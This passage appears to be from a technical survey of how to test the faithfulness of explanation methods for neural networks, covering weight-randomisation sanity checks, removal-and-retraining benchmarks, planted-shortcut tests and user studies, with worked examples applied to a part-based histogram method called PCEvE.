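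They built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image:

- In half of the images, they erased the bottom half of the digit, and the network had to detect whether it was missing.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another learned to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the espresso determined the label. The network reached 77% accuracy.

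On all three, the maps for trained and random networks looked clearly different, with both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation. For the photographs, the trained network's maps marked the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both pictures.

Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods and showed the differences through example images, without similarity scores. Their result still refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network altogether. But the method isn't safe to rely on for ordinary images, where its map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. A fair test needs images that contain something the network should ignore.

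### Noise, and layers that stay intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do badly in the weight test. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method marked most strongly, both were clearly better than gradients and Integrated Gradients at finding regions that mattered to the network.

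They trace part of the contradiction to the similarity measure. For two patches $A$ and $B$ of the maps, SSIM is the product of two factors. One compares the average brightness of the patches, and the other is

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If either map is pure noise, the expected covariance is 0 and this fraction is usually tiny. A method that returned new random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so their good scores may partly reflect that.

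The order of scrambling is the other problem. Random upper layers still receive their input from trained lower layers, which limits how much a faithful explanation can change:

- If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can respond to it either. In a photograph of a man with a fish, the surface of the lake was irrelevant both before and after scrambling.
- Some networks have skip connections, which carry information around a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer of such a network, the 1,000 logits still correlated with the original ones.
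- Strong activity tends to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the next layer's weights are random. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's is larger only about 3% of the time.

A low similarity can therefore mean that a method is noisy, and a moderate similarity can be correct. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling the weights changes the explanations at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

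These objections do not account for every method's failure. The bone X-ray comparison used a completely random network, so the order of scrambling cannot explain why the two maps looked alike.

### Repaired versions of the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. The first, Smooth MPRT, reduces the noise before comparing the maps. It adds slight random noise to the image $N$ times, averages the explanations of these copies, and does the same for the scrambled network:

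$$q = \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat e_i\right)$$

Here $e_i$ and $\hat e_i$ are the original and scrambled networks' explanations of copy $i$, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. They also scramble from the bottom up, so no trained layer feeds into a random one. Fifty copies were enough for stable results.

Smoothing considerably raised the similarity scores of gradient methods and hardly changed those of Guided Backpropagation or LRP, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap between two methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so the noise that smoothing can remove accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

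Efficient MPRT, the second repair, drops the pairwise comparison. It scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The complexity $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values. Suppose 70% of the original network's values fall into one bin and 10% into each of three others. If the scrambled network's values are spread evenly over the four bins, the score is 0.47. A method that returns noise for every network scores about 0, so it no longer has an advantage.

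However, the entropy ignores where the values are. If scrambling moved all the bright pixels from the hair to the feet, the explanation would change completely, but the score would be 0. The measure also needs many values, so it would suit a heat map much better than PCEvE's seven bars.

### Asking about another class

A less drastic test is to leave the network unchanged and compare its explanations of two different classes for the same image. If the maps for "tabby cat" and "payphone" are the same, they cannot explain why the network chose either class. This test avoids another objection from Binder and colleagues, that a scrambled network is unlike any that people would use.

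In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) ran this test on their own method, using one network trained on ImageNet and another trained on 13 kinds of cat. In their examples, the map for the predicted class marked different regions from the maps for randomly chosen classes. When they used the cat network to produce a map for "jaguar" on a picture of a tabby, the map marked only features that the two cats share.

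The class-change test from Oramas and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. Their method selects internal filters whose activity predicts each class's labels, then uses Guided Backpropagation to show where those filters respond. Different classes get different filters, so the maps would probably differ even if the network's output layer didn't use those filters. They also report the test only through example images. They have better evidence from a separate experiment, in which switching off the selected filters lowered the network's accuracy more than switching off random ones.

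Using several classes can also help a method pass the weight test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) builds each map from the gradients of all the logits, not just the chosen class's, and removes features irrelevant to the competition between the classes. With this change, both LRP and the gradient multiplied by the input passed the randomisation tests.

The other class should look quite different, since similar maps for a sports car and a convertible would be no cause for concern.

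For PCEvE, the test needs no further runs of the network, because every run already produces all the logits, but it does need the signs of the bars. If the "male" logit always falls by as much as the "female" logit rises, each part's bar for "male" is the negative of its bar for "female". A researcher who compared only absolute values would then find the two explanations identical and wrongly conclude that PCEvE had failed.

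### Comparing the tests on brain scans

Researchers who study the brain have other evidence against which to compare an explanation. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, trained networks to recognise from a brain scan what a person was doing or feeling, such as moving the left hand, looking at a face or feeling pain. They used three datasets with 44 to 58 people each, and average accuracy on new people was between 78% and 96%. They compared nine explanation methods in three ways:

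- **Agreement with other evidence:** how similar the maps are to a standard statistical analysis of the same scans, and to a summary of 13,459 publications.
- **Faithfulness:** how many of the most highly rated points in the scan they have to set to 0 before the network's accuracy falls to chance.
- **Randomisation:** how much the maps change with random weights or shuffled labels.

| Methods | Agree with other evidence | Faithful | Sensitive to labels and weights |
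|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | yes | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | yes | no | no |
| DeepLift SHAP | no | yes | yes |
| DeepLift, Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient × input | no | yes | no |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. DeepLift measures how each input's difference from a reference affects the output, and DeepLift SHAP averages this over many references.

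No method did well on both agreement and faithfulness. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in brain activity. Neighbouring points in the brain are active together, so a network may need only a few of them, while the standard analysis marks them all. A faithful map should then leave out points that are related to the mental state. Thomas and colleagues recommend methods such as DeepLift SHAP for learning how the network decides, and Guided Backpropagation or gradients for learning about the brain.

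That second recommendation is questionable, because if a map agrees with earlier findings but does not reflect the network well, it is unclear what the network adds to the standard analysis. The faithfulness test also gives some methods an advantage. Setting a point to 0 has a large effect only if its value was far from 0. The gradient multiplied by the input accounts for this distance, whereas a plain gradient can give a high rating to a point whose value is already almost 0.

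Randomisation did not settle the question either, because methods from both sides did well. Thomas and colleagues used DeepLift as the reference for their statistical comparisons, so a "no" in the last column means only that a method's maps changed less than those of the best methods. The maps may still have changed. Binder and colleagues warn against this kind of ranking.

Guided Backpropagation did well on brain scans, although it had failed on photographs and digits. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's argument, because a brain scan contains much activity that a network doesn't need to use.

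### Language models with random weights

The same idea applies to explanations of a network's internal units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the activity of one layer of a language model. Like the transcoders used for attribution graphs, it has many features that are mostly inactive. Researchers often judge it by how well another language model can describe its features. They give that model a feature's description and some texts with marked tokens, and it has to identify the texts in which the marks correctly show where the feature was active.

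Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights:

- the trained model
- the model before any training
- the model with all its weights replaced by noise of the same average and spread
- the same, but with the original lists of numbers that represent each token
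- the trained model with new random numbers in place of each token, as a control

In the largest model, feature descriptions were about as accurate for the randomised versions as for the trained one. Only the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions did worse, which agrees with earlier work on a one-layer model.

The descriptions could still be accurate. Features in the randomised models tended to respond to one token or a few, and "active on this word" can correctly describe such a feature. But it describes the input text, not anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve structure already in the input. If an input is $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are active at a time, a random layer $W$ turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$, which is still a combination of the same few entries. Random layers might also create such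 structure, and the experiments do not determine which effect matters more.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this measure did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. In the trained models, but not in the randomised ones, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as one would expect of features that represent more abstract concepts.

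The study shows that a high average score is weak evidence of learned computation unless the same score is much lower for a randomised model. A comparison with random text, like the one for the signals found by ACC++, does not rule out this problem. The study does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless, and it covers one family of models, with 100 features sampled per autoencoder.

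### Extending the tests to histograms

Lee and colleagues report no randomisation test for PCEvE. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) provides the closest evidence. Its method also covers parts of the image, and its maps became less similar to the originals as more layers were scrambled. PCEvE's bars come entirely from the network's outputs, so they depend on the network, unlike the output of an edge detector. If a network gave the same output for every drawing, all its bars would be 0.

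However, counting which part comes first in each drawing can hide this dependence. Even if all the bars for a scrambled network are tiny, one part still comes first, so the class histogram looks as definite as before. The rest of this section is an inference from the tests on single images, not a published procedure.

Part size alone can produce a clear winner. Suppose a scrambled network simply adds up the pixels $x_i$ with random weights, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $m$ is the value used to cover a part, the bar for part $k$ has a standard deviation of

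$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{i \in k}(x_i - m)^2}.$$

If the hair has four times as many pencil marks as each of the other six parts, its bars are typically twice as large, though they are negative as often as positive. With normally distributed weights, hair then comes first in about 27% of cases and each of the others in about 12%, so hair would have by far the tallest bar even though the network had learned nothing.

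A test of a class histogram could go as follows:

1. Scramble all the weights of the network, 19 times over with different random numbers.
2. Compute the bars for each scrambled network, using the same drawings and the same logit as in the original histogram. The trained network should decide which drawings count as correctly classified, because a scrambled one classifies almost at random.
3. Count the winners and compare hair's share in the trained network with its 19 shares in the scrambled ones.

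If training made no difference, the trained network would have the highest of the 20 shares only 5% of the time. Training the network again from a different starting point would also help, because comparing the two trained networks' histograms shows how much similarity to expect at best.

A second comparison, which needs no network, counts how often each part of the drawing is the one whose pixels change most when it is covered. The resulting histogram plays the same role as the edge detector does for heat maps. It could even reproduce a difference between classes, since female figures may have more hair drawn on them. If it matched the network's histogram, the network's histogram would not be evidence that the network uses hair. The network might still do so, because it can learn to use the amount of hair. This check matters most for the autism task, because the top-ranked part, the face,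 is a large region.

These comparisons should be made before any task-level sum. If hair's share rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in one class during training and fell from 0.4 to 0.2 in the other, the task-level bar would be 0.8 before and after, and the test would not detect either change.

Two networks were trained on the SCAT drawings with different labels, which is close to a label test. Hair ranked first at the task level for both. Both networks may rely on hair, especially if girls more often draw female figures, or hair might rank first whatever the labels were. Training a third network on shuffled labels would help distinguish these possibilities.

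## Testing by keeping or removing parts

Covering or removing features can show whether an explanation picks out the ones the network relies on, whereas randomisation tests show only whether the explanation depends on the network. For example, if a network recognises female figures mainly by their hair, covering the hair should harm its performance on female drawings more than covering any other part. Lee and colleagues tested PCEvE's class histograms in this way and added two other checks.

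### The three checks of PCEvE

In the main check, Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on one class at a time. They tested networks trained on complete images, first on images with only one part visible (plus the torso in drawings) and then on images with only one part missing. They did this for six cases from the autism drawings, the figure-gender drawings and the car photographs.

| Change to the image | Expected result for the top-ranked part | Cases that agreed | Example |
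|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one part | highest accuracy | 6 of 6 | hair raised accuracy on female drawings by more than 50 points |
| Remove one part | lowest accuracy | 5 of 6 | losing the face cost 25 points on typically developing children |

This is very unlikely to be luck. With at least five parts to choose from, guessing at random would pick the best part in all six cases less than once in 15,000 attempts.

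But the agreement partly follows from how Shapley values are calculated. A part's Shapley value is a weighted average of what the part adds to every set of other parts. These sets include the empty set, which tests keeping the part alone, and the set of all other parts, which tests removing it. Together, these two terms have 2/7 of the weight when there are seven parts and 2/5 when there are five. If parts interact only in pairs, the Shapley value is exactly the average of the two terms. In the earlier example with hair, eye and nose, hair alone raises the logit by 3 and removing it lowers the logit by 4, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The check therefore repeats much of the original calculation with the same masking, but measures accuracy instead of the logit.

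The top-ranked part could still have failed. Suppose a network adds 3 to the logit if it sees the hair or the eyes, and 2 if it sees the feet:

| Part | Logit with only this part | Loss when it is missing | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Eyes | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Feet | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The feet have the tallest bar, but hair alone gives a higher logit. Removing the hair does not lower the logit because the eyes are enough. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Explanations Explain?* that a removal test gives two redundant features zero credit each, although equal credit may be more sensible. The one case that failed when Lee and colleagues removed the top part could therefore reflect redundancy instead of a wrong histogram.

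Accuracy on a single class can also mislead. If hair made the network answer "female" for every drawing, showing only the hair would give 100% accuracy on female drawings and 0% on male ones. The gain of over 50 points would be better evidence if it were reported with the accuracy on male drawings under the same conditions.

For the second check, Lee and colleagues gave the network images of single parts and plotted its internal features with t-SNE, a method designed to show high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. They compared the parts with the highest and lowest values in each task-level histogram. Images of the highest part tended to form compact clusters by class, while those of the lowest part were more mixed.

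This is the paper's only check of the task-level histograms, and it relies on visual judgement. It suggests that the network can distinguish the classes from the top part alone, but it doesn't show that the network relies on that part when the rest of the drawing is visible. A larger part may also separate the classes better simply because it contains more of the drawing. A more informative test would train a simple classifier on the features of each part and compare the accuracies with the order of all the bars.

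The third check compared histograms based on human part labels with histograms based on a detector's labels, and found the cosine similarity of 0.99 mentioned earlier. This tests the part labels, not faithfulness, since a method that gave the same histogram for every network would score 1. Two histograms with a similarity of 0.99 can also have different top parts. For example, if hair wins 30% of drawings, the foot wins 26%, and five other parts share the rest equally, swapping the shares of hair and foot gives a histogram with a similarity of 0.99 to the original.

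### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers usually test heat maps by removing many features in sequence. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores for this:

- **Deletion** removes pixels from the image, starting with those the explanation rates highest. The class probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good.
- **Insertion** starts without the image's pixels and adds them in the same order. The probability should rise quickly, so a large area is good.

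Neither score needs people to mark the important regions. The example with hair, eye and nose shows how they work, using logits instead of probabilities and a horizontal axis from 0 to 1:

| Order | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hair, eye, nose | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 1.17 | 0, 3, 5, 5 | 3.50 | 2.33 |
| eye, hair, nose | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1.83 | 0, 1, 5, 5 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
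| nose, eye, hair | 5, 5, 3, 0 | 3.50 | 0, 0, 1, 5 | 1.17 | −2.33 |

The order given by the Shapley values scores best. But the curves depend only on the order of the attributions, so bars of 3.5, 3.4 and 0 would score the same as the correct 3.5, 1.5 and 0. Sarpong and Commey recommend comparing against a random order. The difference between the two areas averages 0 for random orders, because reversing an order reverses the sign of the difference.

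If the filling is the same, inserting the most important features first produces the same images as deleting the least important first, in reverse order. The following two scores are then equivalent. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method* (2024) uses Symmetric Relevance Gain, which subtracts the area for removing the most important pixels first from the area for removing the least important first.

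Tests that keep features and tests that remove them can favour different explanations. For text, sufficiency measures how much the score drops when only the selected words remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when those words are removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Each can also disagree with infidelity, which compares the score changes predicted by the attributions with the actual changes. In the example with redundant hair and eyes, sufficiency gives a better result to an explanation that selects the hair, while comprehensiveness gives a better result to one that selects the feet.

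Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers must justify their choice of measure by the explanation's intended use. A researcher should keep only the hair to test whether it is enough for the network to recognise a female figure, and remove the hair to test whether the network needs it.

### Retraining after removal

The main objection to all these tests is that networks never saw such images during training, so a fall in accuracy may come from the loss of important information or from the strange appearance of the image. To measure this problem, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% on clean images to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on the altered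 photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

Their solution is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-rated 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from random weights on each version.
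4. Measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way. A sharper fall counts in favour of the attribution method.

Hooker and colleagues compared 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets, training five networks for each variant and level of removal, or 1,350 networks in total. The basic methods, including gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than removing random pixels. Two methods that combine maps from several noisy copies of the image did much better.

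But retraining changes what the test measures because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the new network is not the one that produced the explanations. If the original network relied on hair, a network retrained without the hair could learn to use the feet instead and remain accurate, even though the explanation was right. Tan also notes in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* that retraining raises doubts about fidelity to the original model.

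An experiment that Hooker and colleagues offer in favour of retraining also illustrates this problem. They generated data with 16 features that shared a large source of noise. Only four contained information about the label, and the ranking they treated as the worst put the other 12 first. Without retraining, removing those 12 quickly reduced accuracy, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until the informative features began to be removed. But a linear model fitted to these data would normally use the 12 uninformative features to subtract the shared noise from the other four. The original model would then have relied on them, and the fall in accuracy without retraining would have been a correct result about that model. Retraining showed that the data still contained the information about the label after the 12 were removed.

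Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an explanation can improve its ROAR score while losing all information about the model. In their counterexample, the label equals the first of two features, and each model is equally likely to rely on either one. If an explanation correctly marks the feature each model uses, ROAR sometimes removes the second feature, and the label stays easy to predict. An explanation that marks the first feature for every model gets a better score, because ROAR then always removes the label's only source.

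In the 2026 version of the paper, they also blurred attribution maps without using the image or the network. Although this blurring cannot add information about the network, one kind improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. This is probably because blurred maps remove solid blocks of the image, which destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. The results were similar for ROAD (Remove and Debias), which fills gaps with a noisy estimate based on neighbouring pixels to make the mask less visible.

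The shape of a mask can reveal the class. If female figures have larger hair, the rectangle over the hair will tend to be larger, and a retrained network could learn to predict the class from its size. The rectangle would be faint on nearly white paper but obvious in a photograph.

As a compromise, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, continue training the existing network on images, half of which have one random patch covered, so that covered patches are no longer unlike its training data. Because the patch is chosen independently of the image, the mask carries no information about the class. They then cover each patch in turn and calculate the rank correlation between the fall in the logit and the patch's total attribution.

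One adjusted network can be used to compare many methods. Adjusting ResNet-50, a common image network, changed its accuracy on complete images only from 76.12% to 76.92%. With the most damaging patch covered, accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%, which suggests that the original network lost accuracy partly because the gap was unfamiliar. The adjusted network still differs slightly from the original, and the guarantee about masks wouldn't carry over to PCEvE, whose rectangles follow the contents of the drawing.

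### Whether the scores agree

If removal scores measured a stable quality of an attribution method, they should rank methods similarly under reasonable changes to the test. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) compared eight methods across several networks and datasets. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8.

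| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removing the most or the least important pixels first | 0 of 9 |

Some of this variation may be real, since a method can suit one network better than another. The last row is more troubling because the network and images stayed the same. Rankings did, however, remain similar across the training stages of one network. ROAD was no more consistent than ordinary removal in the four settings where Duan and colleagues tried it. They suggest combining the rankings from many settings into one leaderboard, which reduces the influence of any single setting, but the overall winner may still be a poor choice for a particular network.

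Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 methods using 20 measures, 11 of them intended to measure faithfulness. For each method, they tested whether the faithfulness measures agreed on its rank better than random rankings would. Across nine combinations of image dataset and network, the measures passed this test in all nine for Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, in seven for KernelSHAP, in three for Integrated Gradients and in none for occlusion, which covers one region at a time. A researcher could therefore make a method look good or bad by choosing which one or two measures to report.

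The filling is one source of disagreement. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the pixels. It also proves that this can happen even in a linear model. Each test favours the method that matches the kind of change the test makes, as the earlier example of two investments shows. The first investment held far more money, but each dollar in the second earned more. Replacing an amount with zero has a larger effect for the first investment, which favours the gradient multiplied by the input. Adding the same small amount of noise to either has a larger effect for the second, which favours the plain gradient.

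Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 fillings, but this was because the score mainly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal again. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything the network normally sees. Most fillings also led the network to predict some class confidently when the image contained only the filling. None of the existing fillings that Picard and colleagues tested both removed information well and kept the images reasonably normal. They designed a new filling for each network that improves this trade-off.

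Combining the two orders of removal doesn't fully solve the problem either. Earlier work proposed Symmetric Relevance Gain to make rankings consistent across fillings, but Picard and colleagues found that the rankings still varied when they included more methods and fillings. These scores are therefore more useful for comparing explanations of one network under stated settings than for finding the best method in general.

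### A fairer test of a class histogram

PCEvE's accuracy check could be much more informative if the histogram came from one group of drawings and the test used another, with all drawings by one child in the same group. Otherwise, a part that ranks first partly by chance has an advantage when the same drawings test it. This matters most for autism screening. If half of the 100 drawings are by typically developing children, a 25-point fall in accuracy is about 12 drawings. Its standard error is about 6 points, or 9 if two drawings by one child count as one. The fall is clearly above zero but may not be clearly larger than the fall for the next-ranked part.

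A second masking method, such as replacing the hair in a drawing with hair from another drawing chosen at random, would reduce the built-in agreement. The figure would still have hair, so the network couldn't just react to a missing part, although the joins might look odd. If the top part differs between the two methods, the histogram reflects the masking method as well as the network.

It would also help to test all the bars, not just the tallest. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) did this for image networks that output how much evidence each part provides. They compared the predicted effect of removing each part with the actual effect. The rank correlation was at most 0.34 for existing networks and 0.94 for their own, which computes each part's evidence separately. In the existing networks, 75–95% of a part's reported evidence remained after they covered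 the part with the average colour, so that evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image. PCEvE avoids this fault because covering an already covered part changes nothing. Its average bars could still be tested in a similar way, by using them to predict how much the logit falls in new drawings when one or two parts are removed.

The baseline for covering a part should match both its size and its shape. In bird photographs, Song and colleagues covered 30% of each image and retrained the network. Accuracy was 72.7% when the covered pixels were scattered at random and 43.8% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Covering the hair should therefore be compared with covering a rectangle of the same size and shape elsewhere on the figure. If covering the hair lowered accuracy by 20 points and covering such rectangles lowered it by 15 on average, only 5 points would be specific to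 the hair.

The test should also include drawings that the network originally misclassified. Suppose it correctly labels 90 of 100 male figures and mistakes the other ten for female because of their long hair. If covering the hair corrects all ten errors and causes five new ones, accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. A test limited to the 90 correct drawings would show only the five new errors.

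## Testing with a known answer, and with readers

The strongest check of an explanation uses a network already known to rely on a particular feature. Researchers plant the feature in the training data, confirm that the network uses it, and see whether the explanation shows it. This test has a known right answer, whereas the right answer in a removal test depends on how researchers mask the input. An explanation that shows the feature helps only if readers notice it and draw the right conclusion, so some researchers also test explanations on people.

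### A planted watermark

Hinns and Martens ran a test with a known answer on their Segment Attribution Tables, which average heat-map values over named segments. They took photographs of horses and zebras from ImageNet and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra training images. They varied the share of zebra images with watermarks and trained one network for each share. They then measured each network's accuracy on clean test images and on a version of the test set with watermarks added to the zebra images.

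The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence from a share of about 15%. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%, when the accuracy gap between clean and marked test images was 3.6 points. The gap then grew to 50 points, while the watermark's average rank among the segments only moved from about 2.3 to 1.5. At that point, the network had learned only the watermark. It classified every marked image as a zebra and every other image as a horse, so it was always right on the marked set and right half the time on the clean one.

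Accuracy changes late because the network learns the shortcut alongside real features. Even when half of the zebras have a watermark, three-quarters of all training images have none, so the network still needs features such as the eyes.

A few single explanations could easily miss a shortcut like this. If 15% of zebra photographs have a watermark, a person who looks at five random ones has a 44% chance of seeing no watermark. However, Hinns and Martens made their tables from the marked test images. Their experiment shows that the tables can detect weak reliance on a watermark, but not that they can find a watermark that is rare in the images being explained. The watermark also had to be on the list of segments, so they added it by hand in place of "neck", the least influential of the twelve.

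Researchers could test PCEvE in a similar way. Suppose the foot ranks first in 10% of female drawings, and a researcher adds a small mark to the foot in 15% of all female drawings. If the network learns to rely on the mark so heavily that the foot ranks first in every marked drawing, the foot's class-level bar rises from 10% to 23.5%. A similar rise for one of the nine car types would add only 1.5 points to the average over all types. A shortcut planted in one class should therefore be clearest in the sample-level explanations of marked images, weaker at class level and weakest at task level. A mark in the corner of the page would not appear at any level, because no named part covers it.

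### Four kinds of fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods on networks with four kinds of deliberate fault.

| Fault | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | all birds against the sky, all dogs in a bamboo forest | most methods marked the background |
| Wrong labels | 10% of training labels flipped | maps looked alike whether an image's label was right or wrong |
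| Lost weights | random weights from the top layer down | Guided Backpropagation and related methods ignored the higher layers |
| Unfamiliar images | pictures of clothing given to networks trained on other images | maps looked like those of a network trained on clothing, though most ranked the pixels quite differently |

For the first fault, the network distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal, which confirms that it had learned the shortcut. Each method's maps were then compared with two ideal maps, one that gave all the importance to the background and another that weighted the first by the method's own map of the background alone. Every method had a structural similarity (SSIM) of at least 0.78 with the second ideal map.

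That score partly reflects the test's design, because the second ideal map comes from the method under test. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of an image, scored 0.98 on the second comparison but only 0.075 on the first. One other method scored below 0.1 on the first comparison, and the remaining 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The evidence that attributions reveal the background is therefore good for most of the methods but not all.

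The failure on wrong labels is easier to excuse, because a heat map shows where the evidence is and not whether the network draws the right conclusion from it. A network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird may still rely on the dog, and the map should then mark the dog under either label.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier, 2 for one that relied on backgrounds and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. Most participants said the map for the classifier that relied on backgrounds did not mark the part they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected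 the other faulty classifiers more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. The maps might matter more when people cannot judge the predictions themselves.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

In practice, a tester seldom knows which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore compared explanations when people did and did not know the shortcut. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and tied one class to a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on shortcut $c$ for class $j$, they measured

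$$\Pr\left[f(x+c)=j \mid f(x)\neq j\right],$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class for an image without the shortcut and $x+c$ is the same image with the shortcut added. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if this probability was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

The table gives SSIM scores for networks that estimate age from hand X-rays, with the tag as the shortcut. The ideal map marks only the tag.

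| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut network's map of an untagged image, against the normal network's map | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the methods can reveal a visible shortcut if the person looks at an image that contains it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

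The second row simulates a person who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. But by their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the gradient maps of the two networks did differ. The scores don't show whether two normal networks would differ as much, or whether a person could tell what the difference meant.

The third row is the most worrying, because the normal network does not use the tag. In the dog task, gradient maps from the normal network matched the ideal map slightly better than those from the shortcut network (0.76 against 0.71). A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. The same problem affects Hinns and Martens's watermark experiment. The watermark's rank rose with its share in the training data, so the rank did reflect the network, but a tester needs the rank from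 a network trained without watermarks to decide what rank should count as a warning. Adding watermarks to horse photographs and counting how many the network then labels "zebra" would directly measure reliance at 15%.

TCAV, which measures how sensitive the prediction of a class is to a concept chosen by the user, detected the tag and the stripes when given them as concepts, and it gave no false positives for normal networks. It did not detect the blur. Its scores for other concepts, such as medically relevant ones, did not reveal that the network had a shortcut.

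Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. They warned only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. One of the explanations was a ranking of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
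| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rated the shortcut classifier below the midpoint. Among people who had no warning, those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV gave it a median rating one point lower than the normal classifier's, while those shown no explanation rated the two equally. The explanations may therefore have made people less sure of the shortcut classifier, but not enough for them to reject it.

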